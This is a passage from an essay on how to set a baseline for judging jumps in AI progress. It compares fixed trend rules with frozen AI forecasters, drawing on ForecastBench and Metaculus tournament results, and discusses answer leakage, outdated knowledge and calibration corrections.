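A less ambitious alternative is a reference forecaster, a fixed, reproducible procedure whose output everyone uses as the baseline. The simplest kind is a trend rule. For example, researchers might agree to fit an exponential curve to three years of records and call any new record a jump if it is more than six months ahead of the curve. People would still choose the rule, but publishing it beforehand would prevent them from adjusting it to get the result they wanted.

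A fixed rule has trouble with accelerations. In 2024 the doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from seven months to about three and a half. A curve frozen at the old rate would predict a 3.3-fold increase in a year, but the real increase was about 10.8-fold. The best model would be 3.3 times above the curve after one year and 10.8 times above after two. The rule would count every later model as a jump, although none improved on its predecessor by more than usual. If researchers refitted the curve after every release, it would soon match the faster rate, but it would also adjust to real jumps and make the next one look smaller.

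In March 2025, Todd published estimates of what a "continuation of trend" would mean for AI by the end of 2026. He writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that they turned out to be too slow.

Trend rules also need a series of earlier results, and there was none for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem.

### An AI model frozen at a date

An AI model can give a probability even when there is no trend line. If researchers froze a model at the end of 2025, they could ask it for the probability of any event in 2026 and calculate the surprisal once the outcome was known. Anyone with the same model, instructions and background documents could check the result. AI forecasts are no longer much worse than human ones, so this is no longer a poor baseline.

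The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the rest from databases of figures such as share prices. In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

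Metaculus runs tournaments between teams of AI programs ("bots") and professional forecasters chosen for their track records. The table gives the best bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Tournament | Bots' score | Significant lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
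| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The difference had almost disappeared by 2026, though a real one could remain, since *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval of −4.9 to 2.4 for the spring score. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The bot team also has to be selective, since all 274 bots together scored −12.1. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

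Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and seldom updated. The institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges that it has to extrapolate from 2024, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it.

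Copying market prices is an even bigger problem when an AI model serves as the reference forecaster than when it competes in a forecasting contest. If the model repeats the market price, using it only measures how surprised the traders were. Researchers would have to withhold market prices from the model, and nobody knows how much accuracy the best systems would lose without them.

### Leaked answers and old knowledge

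Most claims of a jump concern past events, and a current model asked what it would have predicted may already know the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' own studies and other research, warns that models can't pretend not to know things. It cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend. Answers can also leak in through web searches, because search engines sometimes give an article the wrong date.

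Leaked information about an outcome makes the event look less surprising than it was, as hindsight bias does in people. ForecastBench avoids this by using only questions about future events. A reference forecaster would also have to predict only future events, or else use a model whose training ended before the event and documents that really date from before it.

Freezing the model creates the opposite problem, because its knowledge becomes outdated. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the training data aged. Looking up recent information reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. A model frozen in 2025 might assign low probabilities to much of what happens in 2029 simply because it is out of date.

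Researchers could freeze a new model every six months and use each one only for the next six. But newer models would probably forecast better, so surprise might fall even if AI progress had not become smoother. Running some older models with up-to-date documents would help distinguish better forecasting from smoother progress. Researchers would also have to freeze the software around each model. In one Metaculus tournament, the top five bots with extra software for research and checking beat the same kind of model without it by 5 to 11 points per question.

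### Events without a precedent

AI forecasters have mostly shown their skill on routine questions, while arguments about discontinuity concern unusual ones. The Forecasting Research Institute regards its market questions as a test of judgement about novel events. Good Judgment replies that a forecaster can answer some of them mainly from past data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

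AI progress itself seems to be the hardest subject to forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls it an anomaly because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts as a solution, the surprisal is 4.3 bits. Part of that may only reflect these forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI. Some of the experts Alexander mentions deny that there is a problem.

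One remedy is to correct the forecaster's probabilities using its own record. If the AI events to which it gives 5% actually happen 20% of the time, researchers should treat its 5% as 20%, and such an event would carry 2.3 bits of surprise instead of 4.3. The correction needs many settled questions about AI, and it assumes that the forecaster will be as wrong about a mathematical proof as it was about benchmark scores. Researchers can compare the corrected forecast with a fixed trend rule for benchmarks, but not for the first proof of its kind, because there is no earlier trend.
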